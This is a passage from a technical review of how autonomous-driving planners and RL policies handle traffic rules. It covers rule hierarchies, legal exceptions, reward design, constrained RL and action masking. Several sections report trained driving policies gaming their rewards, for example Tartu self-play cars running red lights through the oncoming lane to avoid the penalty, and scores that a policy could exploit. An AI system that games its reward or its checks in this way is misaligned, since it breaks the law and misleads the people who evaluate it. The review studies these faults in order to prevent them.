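The researchers tested the planner on 150 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, chosen mostly for their complexity. They ran each scene twice in simulation, once with the planner driving and once replaying the recorded human's driving. A separate program checked both drives against 25 rules. On the 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the planner complied at 93.6% of time steps and the humans at 93.7%. The planner did worse than the humans on some individual rules, including the speed limit (97.3% against 99.5%). When the researchers weighted all four tiers equally, the average gap to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage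 points, so ranking the tiers helped a little.

The 25-rule check also flagged the human drivers surprisingly often. It found them too close to something at their side at 45% of time steps, and following too closely at 14%. Strict thresholds seem a likelier cause than the one Hajieghrary and colleagues mainly blame, which is dividing the violations by all time steps, including those where a rule does not apply. Including those steps lowers the percentages. The check requires 1.25 metres of clearance at the side and a following gap of 2.5 seconds, so a driver who keeps the usual two-second gap would constantly fail. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing two drivers in the same scene, but they don't measure how often either broke the law.

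A month later, largely the same team worked out when a weighted sum gives exactly the same trajectory as a strict order (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*). They proved that with squared costs, no finite weight is enough if the planner could gain anything by slightly exceeding a limit. With unsquared costs, suitable weights can exist, but making each tier's weight much larger than the next, as engineers usually do, is a poor way to find them. In nine of eleven types of scene, the weights they calculated were nearly equal across the tiers. The usual ratio of 100 to 10 to 1 made the comfort weight about nine times too small in some scenes. Each weight has to be larger than the gain from breaking its rule, as with the row of trucks.

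That gain changes as the car moves. In the median case, weights that matched the strict order at one time step no longer matched it at the next. The team suggests checking the weights during the drive and solving the full sequence of problems when the weights fail, although its check misses some failures.

### Training a car to make an exception

The planners described so far calculate a trajectory from written rules. A trained policy has no list of rules, so it has to learn the exception. Bogdoll and colleagues made an early attempt at this with reinforcement learning. They built 1,000 simulated scenes in which an object blocks the car's lane, and used 800 for training. The policy received an overhead picture of the road and chose how far to move sideways.

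The reward penalised the policy for breaking any of three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. When the car approached the obstacle, the program cut the penalties for leaving the lane and leaving the road to a tenth of their normal size but kept the collision penalty the same. The policy practised ordinary driving first and then the blocked lanes.

The best version usually got past the obstacle and back into its lane. It learned faster and performed better than a version whose penalties never changed. Most of its failures came from returning to the lane too early. But the simulator used the obstacle's exact position to determine when to lower the penalties. On a real road, that decision would have to rely on sensor data, and a mistake would teach the policy to cross solid lines where it shouldn't. The simulator also lowered the penalty for leaving the road, though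 the legal exception only covers crossing the line.

Two years later, some of the same researchers criticised this method for reducing the rulebook to a single number during training. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) keep separate estimates for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The policy compares its possible actions on safety first, drops the clearly worse ones, and compares the rest on the next goal. Small differences count as ties, since otherwise the car might stand still to gain a tiny amount of clearance.

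The researchers tested the policy at simulated intersections without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, it completed 64% of its drives and collided in 35%, while a standard policy trained on a weighted sum completed 43% and collided in 54%. Even in the lightest traffic, it collided in about 18% of its drives. Keeping the order during training helps, but a policy that crashes this often is far from ready for the road. Lane keeping is also the only one of the five goals that covers traffic law, and the researchers mention traffic lights only as a later addition.

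### Who may grant an exception?

The law allows a car to go round a parked truck, so this is uncontroversial. People disagree much more about whether a car should be able to break a rule when its software calculates that doing so is safer. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021), Reed, Leiman and colleagues examine this question using responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform. The Commission asked whether automated cars should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement.

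Supporters of limited speeding gave the example of a car that is already overtaking when another vehicle comes towards it. Speeding up briefly may be the safest way to finish. Some also thought that a car should be allowed to slow down gradually when it enters a zone with a lower limit, because braking sharply would surprise the driver behind. None of them wanted automated cars to drive much faster than the limit.

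Opponents replied that a car that has to speed to finish overtaking should not have started. They also feared that any tolerance for speeding would become the actual speed limit. Human drivers get some leeway partly because speedometers used to be inaccurate and people lose concentration. Neither reason applies to a computer that measures its speed continuously.

The fear that exceptions will spread is well founded if engineers rank the rules in a strict order. If reducing the risk of injury ranks above obeying the speed limit, even a tiny calculated reduction in risk would justify any amount of speeding. Some supporters proposed limits that would prevent this, such as letting the car speed for at most 5 or 10 seconds. An engineer could add such a limit as another rule, or require a minimum reduction in risk before the car may speed, but someone would have to choose the number.

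Most respondents accepted that a car could drive onto the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic moving. Others wanted no exceptions, because children, older people and people with impaired sight may be unable to get out of the way.

In British law, driving on a footpath is an offence, but a court cannot convict drivers who prove that they did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. The court decides afterwards whether the driver's reason was good enough. A company that writes this exception into its software decides that in advance for every car it runs. This is a strong reason for courts rather than companies to grant exceptions.

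But a car cannot consult a court before it swerves, and forbidding every exception is also a decision made in advance that will hurt some people. It is more practical to let the car make a narrow exception, record it, and have a court judge it later. In some ways this would work better than it does for human drivers, whose minor violations mostly go unseen. The Torc planner, for example, records at every step how far it exceeded each limit, so an investigator can later find out which rule it broke.

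Such a record shows what the car gave up, but not whether it was right to do so. It also covers only the rules the engineers wrote into the planner, and in this case they left out stop signs. A policy trained from examples may leave no such record, and Reed and colleagues argue that this kind of system cannot justify its actions. The court would then have the car's movements and sensor data, but no list of the rules the car weighed.

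The remaining question is who sets the priorities. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues presented their planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car needed about 13 metres to stop. If all collisions ranked the same, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second order accepts a harder impact to avoid blame. A company that pays for the crashes it causes might well prefer this order, while the people in the other vehicles might not. Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not set these priorities, and that national or international regulation should do so after a public debate.

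Reed and colleagues also want legislators to decide, but ask more of them. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions according to values agreed through public consultation. Companies would have to use it, and legislators could revise it based on experience. Reed and colleagues reject letting passengers choose how selfish the car should be.

To adopt a rulebook, a parliament would mainly have to agree on which rules matter more. A goal function would also require it to decide how much speed to give up for a given reduction in risk, and politicians may be reluctant to endorse such a number. But if parliament only ranks the rules, engineers are left to choose the thresholds, and a threshold can determine whether the car moves at all, as the clearance rule shows.

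## How can training teach a car to break rules?

A rulebook works only if the planner uses it in its calculations. A trained policy instead learns to drive from recordings or a reward formula, and either can teach it to break rules that its makers wanted it to keep.

### Copying the drivers in the recordings

In imitation learning, the policy copies the drivers in its recordings, and people break some rules far more often than others. Many of the German motorway drivers that Maierhofer and colleagues checked came too close to the car ahead, while the human drivers in the Torc researchers' Waymo scenes almost always kept to the speed limit. Such recordings would give a policy many examples of tailgating but few of speeding.

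The policy can end up less lawful than the people it copies. Suppose ten drivers reach the stop sign at the same empty junction. Six roll over the line at 10 km/h and four stop. If the policy has to output a single speed and the algorithm minimises the squared error, the best answer is the average, 6 km/h, so the car rolls through every time. A policy that can output several paths avoids this averaging, but if it reproduces the recorded behaviour faithfully, it still rolls through six times in ten.

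It is harder to establish how often finished policies repeat the violations in their data, because someone would first have to find and label those violations. There is better evidence that recorded driving is a doubtful model in general. "Demonstrations record what happened, not what should have happened," write Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, a study led by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They used a Waymo test set in which people had rated several possible paths for each scene. The human driver's actual path scored 8.13 on average, while the best of 128 paths generated by their policy scored 9.14. However, the raters judged overall driving quality, not only legality.

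### When does breaking a rule pay?

Under reinforcement learning (RL), a car learns to break a rule if doing so raises its total reward. Suppose that a violation brings a benefit $b$, such as the reward for getting through a junction sooner. The program subtracts a penalty $P$ when it registers the violation, which happens with probability $p$. On average, breaking the rule then changes the reward by $b - pP$, so training encourages the violation if

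$$b > pP$$

Suppose breaking a rule earns the car 2 points, and the training program detects one violation in ten and deducts 10 points for it. The average penalty is then 1 point per violation, so the car gains 1 point on average each time it breaks the rule. Training therefore makes the violation a habit, even though the penalty is five times the benefit. Engineers could remove the incentive by raising the penalty above $b/p$, the benefit divided by the probability of detection, which is 20 here. They could also improve detection. If the program caught three violations in ten, the original penalty of 10 would average 3 points per violation, which is more than the benefit.

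The probability $p$ can be low for several reasons. Some reward formulas penalise only crashes, so $p$ is the chance that a violation ends in one, which is close to zero at an empty junction. Others penalise the violation itself, but the program misses some violations, and it may miss more in some places than in others. A penalty of 25 works where the program registers one violation in ten, but at a type of junction where it registers one in fifty, the penalty would have to be above 100.

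The policy's own behaviour also affects $p$. If the program never registers one way of breaking the rule, $p$ is zero for that way, and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Breaking the rule that way earns more than the others, so RL tends to find it.

It might seem safest to make the penalty enormous. But a policy that has only just started training also breaks rules by accident. Suppose a completed trip earns $V$ and brings an accidental penalty with probability $q$. Driving then earns $V - qP$ on average, while a parked car earns nothing and breaks no rules. Driving is worthwhile only if $P$ is below $V/q$, so the penalty has to satisfy both conditions:

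$$\frac{b}{p} < P < \frac{V}{q}$$

If a trip is worth 10 points and three trips in ten bring an accidental penalty, the penalty has to be between 20 and 33. With a penalty of 1,000, the average trip loses 290 points, so the car scores highest by staying parked. A parked car gets no more practice, so it may never improve enough to make driving worthwhile. If six trips in ten go wrong, the upper limit falls to about 17, which is below the minimum of 20, so no penalty works. Once only one trip in a hundred goes wrong, any penalty between 20 and 1,000 works.

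*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem for collisions. It suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the driving improves. It also suggests starting with a policy that can already drive.

### Forty cars and three rules

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, tested what penalties do to driving. They simulated 40 cars that shared one policy on a small network of one-way roads without traffic lights. There were three rules: slow down at intersections, keep enough distance to stop, and use the right-hand lane when it is free. At every time step, each car received the reward

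$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i b_i$$

where $v$ is its speed, $v_{\max}$ is the top speed, and $b_i$ is 1 if the car is breaking rule $i$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set every weight $w_i$ to 1 for one group of policies and to 0 for the other. Cars that crashed had to stand still for a while, so they lost reward in both groups.

The simulator didn't prevent any violation, but it penalised every one, so $p$ was 1. The top speed was 50 and the limit at intersections was 10. At the limit, a car earned 0.2 points per time step. At top speed it earned 1 point and lost at least 1. If the simulator had missed half of the violations, driving at top speed would have earned 0.5 points per step on average, so breaking the intersection rule would have immediately earned more than obeying it.

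The policies trained with penalties drove more slowly and crashed less. The researchers then varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. As they added cars, collisions kept rising without penalties but stayed much lower with them. Above a certain amount of traffic, though, congestion kept additional cars trained with penalties from increasing the total distance driven. Wrecks also slowed the cars trained without penalties by blocking their way.

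Talamini and colleagues reported speeds and collisions but not how often the cars broke each rule, so their experiment is only indirect evidence that penalties make cars obey the rules. They also see an advantage in a car still being able to break a rule, for example by overtaking where that is penalised in order to avoid a crash. This is reasonable, but a car trained this way will also break a rule for a worse reason if the reward is high enough.

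### Rewarding a crash

The reward formulas in real research projects have often been much worse than that. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and studied ten of them in detail. One of their tests compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine formulas they could test gave the car that crashed the higher score.

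A scoring formula can easily reward a car for a trip that ends in a crash. Suppose the formula awards up to 100 points for a trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and subtracts 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, and a parked car gets none. If the engineers raise the penalty to 100, the crash scores −50, which is worse than staying parked. But a policy that completes four trips in ten and crashes halfway through the other six still averages 10 points per trip, so training would favour it over not driving.

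For each of the nine formulas, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate above which a car would score higher by staying parked. Even under the strictest formula, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where a high crash rate hardly matters. The low crash penalties also had a purpose, because they helped cars learn to move at all. But a formula that penalizes crashes so lightly will not deter a car from breaking a rule when the only downside is a slightly higher risk of crashing.

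Another common fault, found in at least 13 of the 19 publications, was to reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of the result the designers wanted. One formula penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. A formula can also leave something out, such as stop signs.

Adding "obey the law" to the formula is difficult, even once the rules are encoded. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, time in court or even prison, and these have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all into money, as governments already do when they value a lower risk of death. But if engineers used the actual fine for rolling through a stop sign and the actual chance of getting one, the expected penalty, $pP$, would probably be tiny. The car would then have the same incentive to roll through as a human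 driver has.

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all of them had used trial and error. They trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward formula and started again. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same process. A high reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed, so the researchers lowered it. Later they added a reward for driving in the right-hand lane and tuned it until the driving looked reasonable. Trial and error removes the faults that designers notice, but they may not notice that a car rolls through stop signs on empty streets.

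### What cars learn from each other

In *self-play*, every simulated car runs the same policy, and the policy learns from all of their encounters. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built by researchers at Apple, without any recordings of people. Training rewarded the policy for reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and penalised it for running red lights and stop signs.

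The researchers gave each car its own random set of penalties and gave the policy those penalties as input. Depending on their penalties, some cars drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. When the researchers lowered the red-light penalty setting of the finished policy, it became more likely to run red lights, without any new training. This fits the inequality well, since breaking a rule with a small penalty gained the car more reward than it lost. The researchers included the lawless cars on purpose so that the others would learn to cope with bad drivers.

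With the settings that put safety first, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Incidents here are collisions and departures from the road, so this figure is only weak evidence of whether the policy obeys traffic law. In CARLA, a driving simulator that counts traffic violations, the policy ran almost no red lights or stop signs.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026), from the University of Tartu in Estonia, reported less success with a similar method. The researchers trained their policies on a map of Tartu, where they hope to use them in a real car. In their simulator, a red light was a red line across the lane leading into the junction. A car that crossed the line lost up to 1 point, and reaching a waypoint on the route earned 0.25 points. The line did not extend into the oncoming lane, so the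 policy learned to swerve into that lane, drive round the line and run the light without a penalty.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that collects reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Knox and colleagues find the term unfair, because the policy has correctly optimised a flawed formula. In tests, researchers set the red-light penalty to its maximum, but the cars still used the oncoming lane to run red lights. A higher penalty would not have helped, because the penalty was zero in that lane. Sisask and colleagues propose a second penalty for being in the junction while the light is red.

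The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations on CARLA routes and attributed only about 16% to this trick. In the rest, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, but CARLA counted a violation because the car was not yet fully inside the junction. The training simulator didn't count this, so the policy never had a reason to avoid it. It is also unclear why GIGAFLOW's policy ran so few red lights, since Sisask and colleagues believe its designers modelled lights and penalties in much the same way.

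The researchers did not penalize the Tartu policies for crossing stop lines, because most stop lines in the city belong to give-way signs, where they didn't want the car to stop without a reason. On CARLA's routes, which have stop signs, the car then made the rolling stops that the inequality predicts. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to interact with. In another 24%, it stopped for someone, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

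In 63 staged encounters in Tartu, a car on a main road met a car coming from a side road with a stop line. None of the cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid each other, apparently without using the stop line to tell who had priority. They did learn some other rules that were not part of the reward. In 127 of 128 tests that started in the wrong lane for a turn, the car changed lanes in time.

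Cars that share a policy can follow their own rules about who goes first, even if those rules make traffic on the main road give way, but a human driver on that road would not expect to. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) calls such conventions "alien". *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that self-play policies which maximise reward may not coordinate safely with people. Both papers add human driving to the training in some form. This may well teach the cars who normally goes first, but it can also bring back the habits of the recorded drivers.

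### Scores that overlook violations

Researchers usually judge policies by their scores on standard tests, and these scores can have the same gaps as a reward. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car, but nuPlan, a test based on recorded traffic, ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light can therefore be an advantage in nuPlan.

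NAVSIM v2, another test based on recorded drives, penalizes violations more heavily. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that running a red light or driving the wrong way sets the whole score to zero. No amount of progress can make up for a violation that the test registers. The weakness is that further violations carry no penalty once the score is zero.

According to *MORE* (2026), the test also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording failed the same check. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the labels contain errors and that people sometimes have good reason for a manoeuvre, such as using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The waiver is sensible, but it would also cover a human who ran a red light for no good reason. Some researchers use the test's score as the reward in RL, and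 a policy trained this way would lose nothing by copying the violation in scenes where the waiver applies.

Lu and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind before training on the Waymo ratings. The official score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so a policy could earn a high score with a path that wanders in between. It also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a policy could specialise in the easiest one. They therefore trained with a modified score that checks the path every second and combines the rated paths in fixed proportions. Because they closed these gaps in advance, their work does not show whether a policy would have exploited them.

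Their results do show how a score can rise without much better driving. They trained an earlier policy, Curious-VLA, on 338 of the 438 rated sequences. Its average score rose by 1.33 over all 438, but by only 0.15 on the 100 sequences it had not trained on. Most of the gain came from fitting the training sequences. The researchers' own policy gained 1.26 overall and 0.52 on the new sequences. Neither result is about traffic law, but a company that checks lawful driving on the same sequences it used for training could similarly overestimate how well its cars obey the law.

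### When the company chooses the violation

Some habits that look learned don't come from training. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, because they could roll through stop signs. The software allowed this only at all-way stops, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility also had to be good, and every road at the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Drivers could choose between several driving profiles, two of which, "average" and "assertive", mentioned rolling stops in their descriptions.

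The company decides on a list of conditions like this. Training may have shaped how smoothly the car rolled or how well it detected pedestrians, but the permission to roll did not have to come from training. Tesla removed that permission by switching off the function in a software update. The same inequality applies to a company making such a decision as to the policy, with fines and recalls in place of the penalty.

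The case of Waymo is less clear. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that its cars would drive confidently, and that this may have led to rasher behaviour. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain how Waymo made the change. Engineers could have loosened a hand-written threshold, added recordings of more assertive drivers or changed the reward. A change in the reward is plausible because Waymo trains its driver by RL, but this is an inference. More assertive driving is not necessarily unlawful, since a car can take a smaller gap in traffic without breaking any rule.

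If Waymo did change the reward, it would be hard to separate the company's choice from the effects of training. Suppose the engineers double the reward for progress, so that the benefit of a violation rises from 2 to 4. If the penalty is applied with a probability of 0.1, it now has to be above 40 to outweigh the benefit, and a penalty of 25 is no longer enough. The engineers would have chosen only to make the car more assertive, and training would determine which rules it breaks as a result.

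## Can training be restricted so that the car keeps the rules?

Engineers can restrict a policy's training by deducting points for each traffic violation, capping the average number of violations, or removing unlawful actions from the ones the policy can choose. But according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, most reinforcement learning training rewards a car for completing its task and does not explicitly check whether it keeps the rules.

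### Deducting points

With a rule penalty in the reward, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t - w\,c_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many trips, $r_t$ is the reward for driving at time step $t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the car is breaking the rule and 0 otherwise. Before training starts, the engineers have to choose a penalty $w$ that is large enough to deter violations but not so large that an untrained policy keeps the car parked.

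Even a well-chosen penalty only makes violations less rewarding and doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a policy trained with a correct reward may still behave unsafely in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Starting with easier driving can protect an untrained policy from constant penalties. In *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on recorded German motorway traffic using a four-stage *curriculum*, a series of tasks that become harder. The first stage had at most one other vehicle and a goal 70 metres ahead in the same lane. The last stage had up to 30 vehicles, and the goal could be in any lane.

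The reward covered three rules: keep a safe distance, keep to the speed limit and, in the last stage, don't brake without a reason. At every time step, the car gained or lost up to 0.02 points per rule, depending on how much it kept or broke the rule (the rule's robustness). The formula also rewarded progress and penalised speeds below 2 m/s, which discouraged the car from collecting these points by driving slowly.

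With the rules included, the policy reached its goal more often in the last stage, and its performance dropped less when a new stage began. But it did not collide less often, and in a second curriculum, which had dense traffic from the start, it collided slightly more often than without the rules. Peiss and colleagues did not report how often the cars broke the rules. They also gave the policy the robustness values as inputs, so the extra information may explain the improvement as well as the reward does.

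### Capping the average

In *constrained RL*, engineers choose how many violations they will accept, and the algorithm works out the penalty. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the average reward per trip, $J_c$ is the average number of violations per trip, and $d$ is the cap. To solve this, the algorithm maximises $J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d)$. The number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, does the same job as the penalty $w$, except that the algorithm adjusts it after each round of training:

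$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how fast the multiplier changes. *BAP-SRL* (2026) uses this update to train a policy for a junction in CARLA.

Suppose the cap is 0.1 violations per trip, $\alpha$ is 10 and $\lambda$ starts at 5. If the policy averages 0.6 violations in the first round, $\lambda$ rises to 10. If it averages 0.3 in the next round, $\lambda$ rises to 12. $\lambda$ stays the same when the average is exactly 0.1 and falls when the average is lower.

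This saves engineers from guessing the penalty, because $\lambda$ keeps rising while the registered violations exceed the cap. But the cap applies only to registered violations. If the program registers one violation in ten, a policy that meets a cap of 0.1 violations per trip may commit one per trip. When the Tartu cars ran red lights through the oncoming lane, the simulator registered no violation, so those violations would not have counted towards any cap.

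If training succeeds, the policy's average number of registered violations stays within the cap on trips like those in the simulator. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) points out that the policy may exceed the cap while it is still learning, which matters far more on a public road than in a simulator.

The cap limits the average number of violations per trip, not the number on any single trip. With a cap of 0.1, the policy can break the rule ten times in 100 trips, and it earns the most reward by doing so where breaking the rule gains the most. All ten violations might happen at one busy junction where a lawful car has to wait a long time. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that under such a cap, few violations at one step can make up for excess violations at another.

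A single multiplier also gives violations the same weight in every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this usually makes a policy too cautious in safe situations and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to learn a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each situation $s$. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) applies this to driving. Its multiplier is zero where the car is safe and finite where the car is just at the limit. It would be infinite where no safe option is left, for example if the car is already too close to a red light to stop. These multipliers are learned estimates, so they can be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

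Capping the average number of violations per trip also limits how many trips can contain one. If the policy averages at most 0.01 violations per trip, at most one trip in 100 can contain any, because each such trip adds at least one to the total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost function from this idea. But a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could still break the rule on 1,000 of them.

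*FISAR* (2020) shows that setting the cap on the number of violations to zero is equivalent to forbidding the violation at every step. In practice, this brings back the problem of the parked car. The average number of violations can't be below zero, so $\lambda$ never falls, and it rises after every round in which the policy breaks the rule even once by accident. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists stricter versions, including one that requires every trip to stay within the cap with probability 1. But an algorithm that learns only from sampled trips can't confirm that no other trip would exceed the cap.

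### Removing unlawful actions

*Action masking* prevents the policy from choosing an unlawful action at all. A program checks every available action $a$ in the current situation $s$ and sets $\varphi(s,a)$ to 1 if it can verify that the action is lawful and to 0 if it can't. The policy's original probabilities $\pi(a\,|\,s)$ then become

$$\pi_m(a\,|\,s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\,|\,s)}{\sum_{a'\,:\,\varphi(s,a')=1}\pi(a'\,|\,s)}$$

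Suppose a car is approaching a red light, and its policy would accelerate with a probability of 0.4, hold its speed with 0.3, brake gently with 0.2 and brake hard with 0.1. If only braking is lawful, the mask sets the probabilities of the other two actions to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.3. The car now brakes gently with a probability of 0.67 and hard with 0.33. Because the car never runs the light during training, the policy can't learn to do so, however many points it would earn.

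The program has to check further ahead than the next moment. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop. If the program only forbade crossing the line on red, a car still going that fast ten metres before the line could not stop in time. The program therefore has to verify that each action leads only to situations in which another verified action is available. If the car also starts in such a situation, it never has to break the rule. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by induction, much as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do for the safe distance. The proof assumes that the model covers everything the car and other road users might do, so it fails if someone brakes harder than the model allows.

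*Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) describes an early version for cars, which masks actions that would exceed the speed limit or leave too small a gap. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises driving studies whose masks don't change with the car's situation.

The most direct comparison between a penalty and a mask comes from research on ships. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) encoded the international rules for avoiding collisions in temporal logic. They trained policies to steer a simulated container ship past one other vessel and tested them on about 600 new encounters. Each result in the table is an average over ten training runs.

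| Training | Mask during the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule penalty and mask | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty reduced violations by only about 15%. The mask eliminated them but lowered the share of trips completed by about four percentage points. A more exact penalty might have worked better, because this one depended on the other ship's angle, speed and distance rather than on the encoded rules.

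The last row shows why it matters to use the mask during training. When Krasowski and Althoff added it only after training, the ship still broke no rules, but it reached its goal only about half as often, because it had learned to rely on manoeuvres that the mask blocked. But in 49 encounters reconstructed from real shipping data, adding the mask after training lowered the success rate only from 84.7% to 82.4%. These encounters were less demanding, so the mask presumably had to intervene less.

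Masking is harder on a road than on the open sea. Krasowski and Althoff assumed that the ship observed the other vessel without error, and they allowed only one other vessel because the law doesn't resolve some conflicts among three. For example, a ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn away for another. A car at a junction may have a dozen road users around it. Its camera may also miss a sign, and if the sign isn't in the program's data, the mask allows the car to drive past it. The car also can't learn to cross a solid line to get round a parked truck unless the mask contains an exception for that.

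Cars also steer and brake by continuous amounts, so a program can't check every possible action one by one. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the range of actions instead, but their version requires the lawful range to have the same centre as the full range. A red light breaks this requirement because the lawful range is then all on the braking side.

### Foreseeing a violation

A planner can check its trajectory only as far ahead as it calculates. If it plans two seconds ahead and a violation becomes unavoidable after 2.1 seconds, it may detect the problem too late. Huang and colleagues tried to solve this by training a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. In many reinforcement learning methods, a critic helps train a second network, the actor, which chooses actions. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with a conventional planner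 that proposes physically possible trajectories and eliminates those that would cause a collision.

The reward at each step was mainly the robustness of a traffic rule, so the critic learned to estimate

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}\Big]$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A violation 50 steps ahead therefore still counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. The planner subtracts $V(s)$ from the cost of each situation along a proposed trajectory. A trajectory that is lawful for two seconds but usually leads to a violation later thus costs more than one that doesn't. Huang and colleagues also had to add a reward for progress, because otherwise the estimate fell as the car approached its goal and had fewer steps left in which to earn anything.

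Researchers trained a separate critic for each of three German motorway rules: keep a safe distance, don't drive faster than traffic on the left, and stay in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. They used 100 scenes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no signs banning overtaking, so the researchers inserted one into each scene.

With a sign 300 metres along the road, a planner without the critic began to treat the left lane as worse at 250 metres, and the critic's estimate began to fall at about 230. The estimate fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs time to move over. The 20-metre difference is less than a second of extra warning at 25 m/s. Some of it may come from better information, because the critic received the distance to any sign within 100 metres, while the planner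 without it could detect signs only 50 metres ahead.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic gave low values to a larger area behind each vehicle, including the parts of neighbouring lanes from which a car might cut in. By the end of training, its estimates explained about 90% of the variation in the rewards that followed. Its estimates for the rule about traffic on the left fluctuated much more, probably because that rule depends on how several vehicles interact.

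These results suggest that a critic can learn to anticipate some violations. They don't show that the car commits fewer of them, because Huang and colleagues reported value maps, prediction accuracy and average rewards but no violation rates. To test this, the researchers would have to run both planners through the same new scenes, with the same detection range, and count the violations. The method also doesn't guarantee that the car will keep the rules, because the planner weighs the critic's estimate against other factors and can still choose an unlawful trajectory.

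### Teaching three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues applied rule feedback to a newer kind of policy, a *vision-language-action model*. Their model takes a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements, and an instruction such as "turn left". It outputs a throttle value, a steering value and a written explanation.

They first trained the model by imitation on about 20,000 images from CARLA, in which a hand-written program had done the driving. In the RL stage, the model proposed four actions for each image. A program calculated where each action would take the car over a short time and checked the result against three rules from the UK Highway Code, covering speed, following distance and yielding to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Actions that scored better than the average of the four became more likely. The reward for each action was

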